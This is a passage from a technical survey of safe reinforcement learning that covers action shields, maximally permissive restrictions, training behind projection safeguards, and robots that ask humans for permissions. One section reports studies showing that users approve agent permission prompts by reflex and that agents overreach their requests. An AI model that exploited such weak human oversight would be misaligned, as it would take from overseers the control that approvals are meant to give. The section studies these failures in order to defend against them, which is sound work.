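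*Projection* replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted action, so it needs a measure of distance between actions. It suits numerical actions such as speeds and forces. If the manager limits the robot to 0.5 m/s in the hallway, a proposal of 1.7 m/s becomes 0.5, while 0.3 stays as it is. In general, the component executes

Φ(s, u) = the action a in A_k(s) that minimises ‖a − u‖²,

where u is the proposal. The nearest action is unique if the permitted set is closed and convex, which means that it contains its own boundary and every point on the straight line between any two of its members. A robot that may pass a pillar on the left or the right, but not drive into it, has a permitted set with a gap in the middle. A proposal to drive straight ahead may then have two nearest permitted actions.

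*Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines projection with a fallback. The governor looks for the action nearest to the policy's proposed action that satisfies the current constraints and brings the next state into a precomputed safe set, whatever disturbance occurs. If no such action exists, a backup controller takes over. From any state in the safe set, with a suitable target setting, this controller satisfies the constraints at every later step and eventually returns the system to the set. The system therefore always stays within its constraints if the governor finds such an action at the first step.

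Masking requires the whole permitted set before each choice. Replacement and projection only have to check one proposal and find one safe action, which Jin and colleagues say often takes less computation. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls a component that restricts the choice in advance a *pre-shield* and one that checks the proposal afterwards a *post-shield*.

### Why checking one step ahead is not enough

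When the manager forbids a state, a one-step test blocks only the actions that can lead directly into it. This can leave the robot trapped, as in the earlier example of the one-way corridor. The trap can also lie several steps away and depend on something the robot does not control.

Suppose the robot works in a building with five locations, and the laboratory is forbidden. The lobby and the corridor lie on an emergency route where the robot cannot stop or turn around. A ramp leads from the lobby to the office if a fire door is open and to the corridor if it is closed. The robot does not control the door.

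| Location | Action | Possible next locations |
|---|---|---|
| Mail room | hallway | office |
| Mail room | wait | mail room |
| Mail room | lift | lobby |
| Office | return | mail room |
| Lobby | ramp | office or corridor |
| Corridor | forward | laboratory |

The one-step test permits the lift, because the lobby is not forbidden. It also permits the ramp, which leads to the office or the corridor. If the door is closed, the robot arrives in the corridor, where the permitted set is empty because the only action leads into the laboratory. Looking two steps ahead from the mail room would not have prevented this, since the laboratory is three steps away by that route.

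### Deleting actions until nobody gets stuck

The remedy is to work backwards from the forbidden states, much as Zuo and colleagues work backwards from the end of an episode:

1. Mark every forbidden state as unusable.
2. Delete every action that can lead to an unusable state, however unlikely that is.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left as unusable. If this marks any new states, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

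In the example, the first round deletes "forward", which leaves the corridor without an action. The second round deletes the ramp, because it can lead to the corridor, and leaves the lobby without an action. The third round deletes the lift. The mail room still has the hallway and waiting, so the procedure stops. The permitted sets are now {hallway, wait} in the mail room and {return} in the office. A robot that starts in either place can choose from these sets forever without entering the laboratory.

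In a finite model, the procedure always ends because there are only finitely many actions to delete. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* treats the same calculation as a game in which the environment picks the outcome of each action and tries to force a violation. The states that remain are called the *winning region*. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) states that the computation needed to build and solve such a game is proportional to the number of states.

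A restriction is *nonblocking* if an agent that obeys it never reaches a state with no permitted action. The one-step test fails this condition in the corridor. A restriction is *maximally permissive* if it forbids only what must be forbidden to meet the safety requirement. Permitting the agent only to wait in the mail room would be safe and nonblocking, but not maximally permissive, because the hallway is also safe.

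A shield is *minimally intervening* if it overrides a proposed action only when executing that action would make safety impossible to guarantee. A shield that enforces the maximally permissive restriction has this property because, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains, any action it blocks can lead outside the winning region. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* points out that pre-shields and post-shields can therefore use the same restriction.

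There is a single largest safe restriction because safe restrictions can be combined. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017) defines a safety controller as a rule under which every possible next state is safe and has a permitted action, which is essentially the test of Krasowski and colleagues. If two rules satisfy this definition, so does a third that permits whatever either of them permits, because each action it permits leads only to safe states where one of the original rules still permits an action. Combining all the safe rules therefore gives the largest one, which the deletion procedure finds.

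Minimal intervention leaves the agent free to choose its actions where possible but does not ensure that it finishes its task. For example, a robot that waits in the mail room forever satisfies all three definitions. Jin and colleagues also warn that an agent whose shield intervenes only at the last moment may oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there.

### What the environment model must contain

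The deletion procedure needs a list of the states each action can lead to, but not rewards or probabilities. It treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a certain one. If the list includes outcomes that never occur, the procedure may delete harmless actions. Omitting a possible outcome is more serious. For example, if the model omits the possibility that the fire door is closed, the ramp seems to lead only to the office, so the lift stays permitted and the robot can end up in the corridor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* explicitly requires the shield to work only in environments that conform to the model.

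Continuous quantities such as position and speed must be divided into cells before the procedure can run. Meyer and colleagues note that the number of cells typically grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per variable, six variables give a trillion combinations. They therefore divide the system into smaller models that share some variables and compute a restriction for each. This takes less computation than using a single large model and is less cautious than using models that share no variables.

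When no model is available, designers can try to estimate a safe region from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura et al., 2026) presents a method that searches for a set of states in which the agent can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The method starts with the whole safe region and repeatedly discards states for which a cautious estimate of this probability is too low. It assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features, and its shield needs an initial safe set. The estimate's statistical guarantee applies to a set chosen independently of the data. If the same data are used to search for the set, the result is only a candidate until a separate argument certifies it.

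Allowing a small probability of failure also means that the union of two safe sets of permitted actions is no longer always safe. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, give an example in which the agent may reach a bad state with probability at most 0.3. It chooses between actions a and b in one state and between c and d in another. Choosing both a and c leads to the bad state with probability 0.36, while the other three combinations are safe. Forbidding either a or c is therefore enough, but permitting every action that either restriction permits allows a and c together.

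In that case, no single largest permitted set can be written down state by state. The designer could list the forbidden combinations instead, but Junges and colleagues show that the number of minimal forbidden combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states. They compute one safe restriction at a time, let the agent learn the best policy within it, and look for another restriction that permits something new.

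### Training a policy behind a safeguard

A safeguard can also operate while the policy is still learning, so that exploration stays within the permitted set. If the robot proposes 1.7 m/s and the safeguard executes 0.5 m/s, the learning algorithm can attribute the resulting reward to either speed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares the two options for actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates long-run reward. In the *safe-environment* version, the safeguard is part of the environment. The algorithm learns the value of proposing 1.7 m/s and receives no information that the safeguard changed the speed. In the *safe-policy* version, the projection is the last step of the policy itself. The algorithm learns the value of the executed 0.5 m/s and uses the derivative of the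 projection to calculate how changing the proposed speed would affect the executed speed.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both versions. Every learning update is also identical for algorithms such as A2C, which use a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only state values. The versions differ for algorithms such as TD3, which use a deterministic policy and a critic that evaluates individual actions.

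The difference comes from what the paper calls *action aliasing*, in which the safeguard maps several proposals to the same executed action. Under the speed limit, proposals of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.7 m/s all become 0.5 and lead to the same reward and next state. Suppose the best speed is 0.3 and the policy proposes 1.7. In the safe-environment version, an accurate critic gives every proposal above 0.5 the same value, so its slope is zero there and gives the policy no signal to slow down. In the safe-policy version, the critic evaluates only permitted speeds, but the projection returns 0.5 for every proposal above the limit. The projection's derivative is therefore zero for those proposals, and the learning signal is lost at the projection rather than in the critic.

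When actions have several dimensions, the policy loses only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary of the permitted set, so it can still learn to move along the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues argue that aliasing is worse for the safe-policy version, because the zero derivative follows from the projection itself. In the other version, the critic is flat only if its value estimates are accurate, and a real critic's errors can leave a useful slope.

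The usual remedy in the safe-environment version is to subtract a penalty w‖u − Φ(s, u)‖² from the reward, where w is an adjustable weight. With w = 1, the penalty for proposing 1.7 is 1.2² = 1.44, and it shrinks as the proposal approaches 0.5. An ideal learner loses no reward, because it can propose 0.5 directly and avoid the penalty. Fang and colleagues use a similar penalty in Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state.

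A reward penalty cannot fix the zero derivative in the safe-policy version, so earlier methods add the squared distance between the proposed action and the permitted set to the policy's loss. This term moves proposals to the edge of the permitted set but not into its interior, and it ignores later consequences. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total future penalty of each proposed action.

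The experiments covered four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each version was trained seven times and evaluated on ten random seeds. The table gives mean returns for TD3. For methods that use a penalty weight, it shows the result with the best of four weights. Values closer to zero are better.

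| Task | Safe environment | With reward penalty | Safe policy | With added distance term | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the safe-environment version did clearly better than the safe-policy version on three of the four tasks, as the analysis predicts, and several safe-policy training runs did not converge. With a remedy, at least one form of the safe-policy version matched or beat the penalised safe-environment version on every task in the paper's statistical tests. It also took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The differences in the table need some caution because the best weight varied by task and returns varied widely between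 runs, with standard deviations of around 20 in the navigation task.

Reducing the safeguard's interventions did not always improve performance. In the quadrotor task, a reward penalty cut interventions from about 194 per test run to 46 and improved the return. In the building task, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. To avoid being overridden, a heavily penalised learner can stay further from the boundary than it needs to.

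### Keeping safe behaviour in the network itself

A policy that relies on a safeguard may be unsafe without it. *SafeAdapt* criticises run-time shields because, when developers retrain a network for a new task, a shield can hide that the network no longer behaves safely on its own in the old one. The method instead limits how far retraining can move the network's parameters, so that the policy stays safe on the old task without a shield.

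One method begins with a rule that labels each action in each state of the old task as safe or unsafe. It lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there. It then computes a lower and an upper limit around each of the trained network's parameters, so that for any network within these limits, the most probable action is safe in every listed state. During retraining, it resets any parameter that crosses a limit to that limit.

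Checking each network in the box separately is impossible, so *SafeAdapt* calculates a lower bound on the total probability of the safe actions across the whole box. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability exceeds m/(m + 1), the most probable action must be safe. For the robot in the mail room, the hallway and waiting are safe, so m = 2 and the threshold is 2/3. If the total exceeds 2/3, at least one safe action has a probability greater than 1/3, and the laboratory has less than 1/3. The test can reject a network whose most probable action is safe. For example, if the hallway had probability 0.45, waiting 0.15 and the laboratory 0.40, the hallway would be the most probable action, but the safe total of 0.60 would be below the threshold.

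The guarantee assumes that the deployed agent always takes its most probable action. An agent whose network passes the test could still enter the laboratory almost a third of the time if it samples its actions from the network's probabilities.

The experiments used two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes move between the old task and the new one. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, and their positions change. *SafeAdapt* compares its method with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. These are the averages over ten runs on the standard 4×4 Frozen Lake:

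| Method | Old task: share of listed states with a safe choice | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Unsafe choices in 12% of the listed states made nine in ten episodes unsafe, presumably because the agent usually passed through those states. In Poisoned Apple, the other two methods chose safely in 93% of the listed states, and the remaining states never came up in the test episodes. SafeAdapt again reached 100% and earned 0.96 on the new task, the same as unrestricted retraining.

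On a different Frozen Lake layout, enlarged from 4×4 to 8×8, SafeAdapt stayed fully safe on the old task, but its success rate on the new task fell from 1.00 to 0.88. The box may not contain a network that performs well on the new task. The method also needs a finite list of states, and its bounds can become too conservative for larger networks. The certificate doesn't cover the holes in the new task, because the labels describe only the old task.

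The certificate depends on those labels, so whether it remains valid after the permitted set changes depends on whether the update adds or removes permissions. If an update only adds permissions, the certificate still holds, but the box may be tighter than necessary and exclude networks that use the new actions.

If an update removes an action, the certificate fails wherever that action might be the most probable one. After the office robot's first update, all the actions in the mail room are permitted (the laboratory, the hallway and waiting), so the mail room is not on the list and the certificate does not cover it. When the manager withdraws permission for the laboratory, the mail room goes on the list, and a network trained to maximise reward probably chooses the laboratory there. *SafeAdapt* cannot build a box around an unsafe network, so the developers would first have to retrain the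 network to avoid the laboratory and then compute a new box. In the meantime, a mask can keep the robot compliant by blocking the laboratory route from its next action onwards.

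## How can an agent ask a human to permit more?

An agent under default-deny may be unable to do its task with the actions it is allowed to take. It can ask a person to permit more, but each question takes some of that person's time. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, work out which questions a robot should ask so that it needs as few as possible on average.

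In their example, a user tells a robot that is new to a building to turn off a switch. The robot can reach the switch by crossing a carpet, which makes the carpet dirty, or by going through a room, where it has to move one of two boxes and open a door. The user has said nothing about the carpet, the boxes or the door, so for now the robot is not permitted to use any of these routes.

### Free, locked and unknown features

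The robot describes its surroundings by *features*, such as its own position, the cleanliness of the carpet and each box's location. As in the 2018 model of Zhang and colleagues, each feature is *free* to change, *locked* or *unknown*, and the robot treats unknown features as locked. The robot asks about one unknown feature at a time, and the human's answer determines whether it becomes free or locked.

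The human's answer is the input h_k. If the answer is "free", the update is a relaxation, because the robot may now enter states in which that feature has changed. If the answer is "locked", the permitted sets stay the same, because the robot was already leaving that feature unchanged, but it can now stop asking about routes that require changing it.

To find the best policy for the current groups, the robot solves a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The variable x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. The robot maximises Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) over non-negative x, subject to three conditions:

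- Σ_a x(s′, a) = 1[s′ = s_0] + γ Σ_(s,a) x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′. Visits to a state must equal the arrivals there, plus one if it is the starting state s_0.
- Σ x(s, a) ≥ δ, summed over all actions in the goal states.
- x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

Without the condition on goal states, the robot could comply by standing still. With γ = 0.9, a single visit to the goal after n steps contributes 0.9^n, so with a threshold of δ = 0.1 the robot must get there within 21 steps. The robot recovers its policy by dividing x(s, a) by the sum of x(s, a') over all actions a' in s.

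The programme also excludes the same actions as the deletion procedure in the previous section, because any action that could lead to a banned state would produce visits to that state, and the third condition sets those visits to zero.

### When to stop asking

The robot stops asking as soon as the programme has a solution, because it then has a safe policy that reaches the goal. It also stops if the programme has no solution even when all the unknown features count as free. No further answer could help in that case, so the robot tells the user that it cannot do the task safely. In the worst case, it has to ask about every unknown feature before it can stop.

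The robot cannot use these tests to choose its next question, so it lists its *dominating policies*, the policies that would be best under at least one possible division of the unknown features into free and locked. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues gave a procedure for finding these policies. It first treats all the unknown features as free and notes which of them the best policy changes. It then locks combinations of those features and solves the problem again, until no new features turn up. In the 2018 version of the switch example, four features matter, and the procedure can skip 11 of their 16 combinations. It never locks a third box or a third door, because no dominating policy changes them.

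A smaller example has two routes to the switch. The upper route changes features 1 and 2, and the lower route changes features 1 and 3. Neither route changes feature 4, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. No safe policy exists if feature 1 is locked, or if features 2 and 3 are both locked, because each route would then change a locked feature.

The condition for success uses *irreducible infeasible sets*, a concept from linear programming. Each is a group of features that blocks every route when all of them are locked, but leaves a route open if any one of them is free. Here the sets are {1} and {2, 3}. A safe policy exists once each set contains a feature the robot knows is free, so the robot must know that feature 1 and either 2 or 3 are free.

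Both conditions have the form of a *set-cover problem*, in which one picks items until every set on a list contains a picked item. Unlike in an ordinary set-cover problem, the robot picks only the question, and the user's answer determines whether the robot gets closer to finding a safe policy or to proving that none exists.

The paper also gives a shortcut for computing the infeasible sets, which is to take every group of features that shares exactly one feature with each route. This can miss infeasible sets. For example, if three routes change features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, locking any two features blocks all three routes, but each pair shares two features with one of the routes, so the shortcut finds no infeasible sets. An algorithm that relies on it would then conclude, before asking anything, that a safe policy exists. Solving the linear programme would reveal the mistake, and computing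 the sets from their definition avoids it.

### Which question to ask first

Suppose that feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each, independently. The best plan starts with feature 1. If it is locked, the robot stops after one question. If it is free, the robot asks about feature 2 and stops if that is free too. Otherwise it needs a third question, about feature 3. The expected number of questions is

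0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7.

A simpler rule is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. Both routes have a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the robot may pick the upper one and ask about feature 2. If that is free, a question about feature 1 settles the matter. If it is locked, the robot turns to the lower route and asks about feature 3. It can stop there if feature 3 is locked, but otherwise has to ask about feature 1 as well. The expected number is

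0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24.

The simpler rule puts off the one question whose answer can rule out both routes at once.

Finding the best plan takes a number of calculations that grows as 3^m for m relevant features, because each can be free, locked or unknown. That is almost 4.8 million combinations for 14 features. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose one question at a time. Their *set-cover heuristic* gives each feature the score

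p × (share of uncovered infeasible sets containing it) + (1 − p) × (share of uncovered routes containing it),

where p is the probability that the feature is free. Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, while features 2 and 3 score 0.5 each, so the robot correctly starts with feature 1.

If the robot knew whether a safe policy existed, it could focus on the matching set-cover problem, where a known theorem guarantees that greedy choices are close to optimal. Because it does not know, the combined score has no such guarantee. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the heuristic still begins with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. A safe route has only a 17% chance of existing, and asking about features 2 and 3 first lowers the average to 2.09.

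A second heuristic finds the better order in this case. For each possible question, it estimates how many more questions the robot would need to ask after each answer. The estimate combines the work left to establish a safe policy with the work left to rule one out, each weighted by its probability. Computing those probabilities makes this heuristic somewhat slower.

The experiments used a 6 × 6 grid with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets, all placed at random. The robot didn't know which carpets it was allowed to dirty. Over 200 trials for each number of carpets, both heuristics asked nearly as few questions as the optimal plan and fewer than the simpler rules. With 14 carpets, the optimal method took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either heuristic. Both heuristics stayed close to optimal when the carpets were mostly free or mostly locked, whereas some simpler rules did well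 only at one extreme. On a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, the robot had five seconds to list routes and infeasible sets and then worked from incomplete lists. The slower heuristic again came closest to the fewest possible questions.

### Asking for something better

In the 2018 paper, the robot already has a safe policy and is looking for a better one. It may interrupt the user only once, with a question about at most k features. Zhang and colleagues assume no probabilities there and choose the question by *minimax regret*. The regret of a question is the reward the robot loses by asking it instead of a different one. The robot computes each question's largest regret over all possible answers and asks the question for which this is smallest.

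For example, the office robot can deliver its parcel through the hallway for a reward of 6. If it may open the laboratory door, it can squeeze past a trolley and earn 9.5, or earn 10 if it may also move the trolley. If it may open the storeroom door, it can go through the storeroom and earn 9. It can ask about two of these three features.

| Question | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| laboratory door and trolley | only the storeroom door is free: 6 instead of 9 | 3 |
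| laboratory door and storeroom door | the laboratory door and trolley are free: 9.5 instead of 10 | 0.5 |
| trolley and storeroom door | the laboratory door and trolley are free: 6 instead of 10 | 4 |

The robot should ask about the two doors. The greedy method Chain of Adversaries instead starts from the most valuable route and asks about everything on it, here the laboratory door and the trolley. If the user refuses the door, permission to move the trolley is useless.

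The 2018 experiments consisted of 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, where a carpet-free path along the edge was always safe. The algorithm matched an exhaustive search wherever the two were compared and took much less time for larger questions. The greedy method did about as well for small k but fell behind as k grew, with the largest gap at four features per question and ten relevant carpets.

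A poor choice of question cannot make the robot unsafe, because the robot computes its final policy only from features it knows to be free. Designers can therefore use rough approximations to choose questions, though the robot may earn less reward or ask more questions as a result.

### How far the answers can be trusted

That guarantee assumes that the user's answers are correct. Software agents often ask for approval before they act, and evidence suggests that users give many of these approvals carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50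 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Errors at that rate would make the robot's questions almost useless. In the two-route example, the upper route has a 30% chance of being safe before the robot asks anything. If the user always approves a free feature but also approves a locked one 86.4% of the time, the rate at which the testers approved the dangerous command, then approval of both the route's features raises that chance only to 0.3 / (0.932 × 0.9456), or 34%. The decline over a session is also a reason to ask few questions, since later answers may be worse.

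Settling permissions in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The standing rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than case-by-case approval did, by 20 percentage points. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, but an agent cannot tell from a "yes" whether the person considered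 the request or approved it by reflex.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the user and the robot understand the features in the same way. This is more likely for a carpet than for software. Yan tested how well a language model could label software tools by what they can do, using 100 tools chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. The model's full set of labels matched the human consensus for 69% of the tools, and its main label matched for 90%. If an agent labels a tool that deletes data as "modify", a user who permits modification also permits deletion without knowing it.

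The method also assumes that features are independent. If one answer implies another, the robot may waste questions. For example, if features 2 and 3 in the two-route example are always both free or both locked, a robot that knows this needs 1.5 questions on average, while one that ignores it still needs 1.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if all boxes have the same status, the robot should ask about only one.

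The more serious failure occurs when permissions depend on each other. In an example from the 2018 paper, a user may not mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay closed. If the robot asks about each door separately and is told "free" both times, it may open both and let the cat out. Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that permission decisions depend on scope, risk, task and environment, and that people also care whether an action can be undone.

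The robot can ask more specific questions, such as whether it may open a door if it closes it before the task ends. This increases the number of possible questions, in the worst case to the number of states. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) replaces yes-or-no permissions with a penalty for side effects, which the agent learns from human feedback. As with the fine for entering the laboratory, a reward-maximising agent may still cause a side effect if the reward is large enough.

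Finally, answers in this model are permanent, so the free and locked groups only grow. The argument for greedy questioning relies on this. If the user withdraws permission for feature 1 after the robot has set off, both routes become forbidden at once.

### Asking while learning

Unlike the robot discussed so far, the agent in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) has to learn how its actions affect its surroundings. The paper's method, SABRE, lets the agent ask a person between episodes whether a given action in a given state is safe. The agent can ask only about states it has already seen, but it doesn't have to try the action first.

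The designer supplies a class of candidate rules, each of which labels every action in every state as safe or unsafe. The agent discards the candidates that contradict an answer. Its permitted set is then

A_k(s) = {a : every remaining candidate labels a safe in s},

together with the action of a fallback policy that the designer knows to be safe, such as staying put. New answers can only remove candidates, so the permitted sets never shrink.

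Suppose a cleaning robot moves towards a staircase in steps of half a metre. Under each candidate rule, moving forward is safe down to a certain distance from the stairs, and the robot knows only that it is safe at 2 metres. It moves to 1.5 metres, where the candidate rules give different answers, and stops. After the episode, it asks whether moving forward from there is safe. If the answer is yes, it can move to 1 metre in the next episode and ask again, but if the answer is no, it can infer that moving forward is also unsafe at every shorter distance without going there.

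SABRE deliberately seeks out states where the candidates disagree. It temporarily replaces the task's reward with a reward for reaching these states, and trains a policy on it using only actions known to be safe. After enough rounds of questions, it trains a final policy on the real reward. A simpler agent would pursue the real reward throughout and ask whenever it got stuck, but Bennett and colleagues point out that there would be no limit on how many questions it might need.

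Under its assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action, and with high probability its final policy is within ε of the best safe one. The number of questions it asks grows with H² log(1/ε), where H is the length of an episode, while the number of episodes grows at least with H⁴/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the expression for questions by 3 and the one for episodes by 100. In a small test with five-step episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and reached a near-optimal return. Its questions covered roughly 0.2% of the state–action pairs it encountered. An ordinary learning algorithm reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions while learning.

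The safety guarantee fails if the true rule is not among the candidates. If the cleaning robot's candidate rules depend only on distance, a "yes" on a dry floor also permits the same step on a wet one. Assuming a safe fallback policy is also a strong assumption, because stopping is not safe everywhere. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) does not assume a known safe policy for every state, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and relies on a particular statistical model of safety.

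*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) covers settings where a single mistake can be permanent. Its agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the share of steps on which it asks for help tends to zero. These results require that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

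### When several people must agree

Sometimes more than one person has a veto. If three people each consider a feature free with probability 0.6, independently, all three consider it free only 21.6% of the time. A robot that asks them in turn and stops at the first refusal asks an average of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 questions per feature.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study a related problem that arises when an organisation may release an AI system only if every stakeholder accepts it. The organisation chooses a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each of m options, such as sending 90% of requests to one model and 10% to a safer one. Each stakeholder accepts a lottery if its expected value to them reaches a personal minimum. The algorithm has no direct access to the values or minimums. It can only propose lotteries to stakeholders,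 who accept or reject them.

In one of the paper's examples, no single option satisfies all three stakeholders, but a lottery with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 does:

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The algorithm proposes a lottery and asks the stakeholders one by one whether they accept it. When somebody rejects it, the algorithm mixes an option that person accepts with one they reject, and repeatedly halves the interval in which their answer changes until it knows exactly which lotteries they would accept. It then proposes a lottery that satisfies everybody whose limits it has learned, and continues until all accept or no such lottery remains. For n stakeholders whose values and minimums are multiples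 of ε, this takes on the order of n² + nm log(1/ε) questions. Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions must depend on both n and log(1/ε). If values could be arbitrary real numbers, no finite number of questions would always be enough, because two stakeholders might agree on only one exact mixture.

Like the robot's search for a safe route, the algorithm may end by proving that none of the available options is acceptable. The organisation then has to add options, such as a safer mode of operation. The method assumes that stakeholders answer without error, and handling noisy answers remains future work.

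A lottery can also include an option that a veto would forbid. Stakeholder B rejects option 1 by itself but accepts a lottery that selects it a quarter of the time. That is reasonable if B cares about average risk, as with the budget in a constrained MDP. But if B means that option 1 must never happen, the permitted set must exclude it. If C's objection to option 2 and A's objection to option 3 are read the same way, no option is left.

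## How can corrections, labels and observations redraw the set?

A person watching a robot may push its arm aside or mark part of a recording as unsafe. The robot's sensors may show that a slope is gentler than assumed. Unlike the answers "free" and "locked" in the previous section, these inputs don't specify which actions are permitted. The update rule U has to infer that from a model of how the input relates to safety, so an error in the model can make the permitted set wrong.

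### Corrections that rule out possible constraints

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, let a person correct a robot while it is moving. The robot uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which means that it plans several steps ahead, takes the first action of the plan and then plans again. Every plan ξ must satisfy g_θ(ξ) ≤ 0, where

g_θ(ξ) = φ_0(ξ) + θ_1φ_1(ξ) + … + θ_rφ_r(ξ).

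The designer chooses the features φ, such as speed or position. The robot has to learn the weights θ, which describe what the person considers safe. The person gives only a direction, such as "left" or "slower", and the method ignores how hard they push.

To choose a plan, the robot minimises

B_θ(ξ) = J(ξ) − η ln(−g_θ(ξ)),

where J is the cost of the task and η > 0 sets how cautious the robot is. The second term grows without limit as a plan approaches the edge of the safe region, so the robot keeps some distance from it.

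Xie and colleagues make two assumptions about corrections. On average, the direction of a correction reduces B when B is calculated with the person's own weights. The plan was also still safe when the person stepped in, since there is no point in correcting a car after it has crashed. Let Θ_i be the region of weights that remain possible after i corrections. A correction in direction a_i to the plan ξ_i then gives

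Θ_i = Θ_(i−1) ∩ {θ : ⟨a_i, ∇B_θ(ξ_i)⟩ ≤ 0 and g_θ(ξ_i) < 0}.

The gradient ∇ measures how B changes with the robot's actions, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. Both conditions are linear in θ, so in two dimensions each cuts the region along a straight line.

Suppose the office robot carries an open container of liquid. The person considers a speed v safe if θ_1v + θ_2w ≤ 1, where w is how full the container is, from 0 to 1. At first, each weight could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so Θ_0 is a square, and the robot starts with the weights at its centre, (0.5, 0.5). With a half-full container, these weights permit speeds up to 1.5 m/s. If J = −v and η = 0.5, the robot drives at 1 m/s. The person signals "slower".

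The first condition keeps only weights with 1.5θ_1 + 0.5θ_2 ≥ 1, for which slowing down from 1 m/s would reduce B. The second keeps only weights with θ_1 + 0.5θ_2 < 1, for which 1 m/s was still safe. Together they leave a slanted strip with a quarter of the square's area. The robot adopts the weights at the centre of the strip, (0.625, 0.5), which lowers the speed limit to 1.2 m/s and its actual speed to 0.7 m/s. If the person had signalled "faster", half of the square would have remained.

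By "centre", the method means the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside the region. The line from the first condition always passes through the robot's current weights. If these were near a corner, a cut might remove only a sliver, but a cut through the centre removes a substantial part whatever its angle. With r weights, every correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume. Let V_0 be the volume of the initial region and V_H the volume of a ball of acceptable weights inside it. The robot then finds acceptable weights within

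K = ⌈ln(V_0/V_H) / −ln(1 − 1/r)⌉

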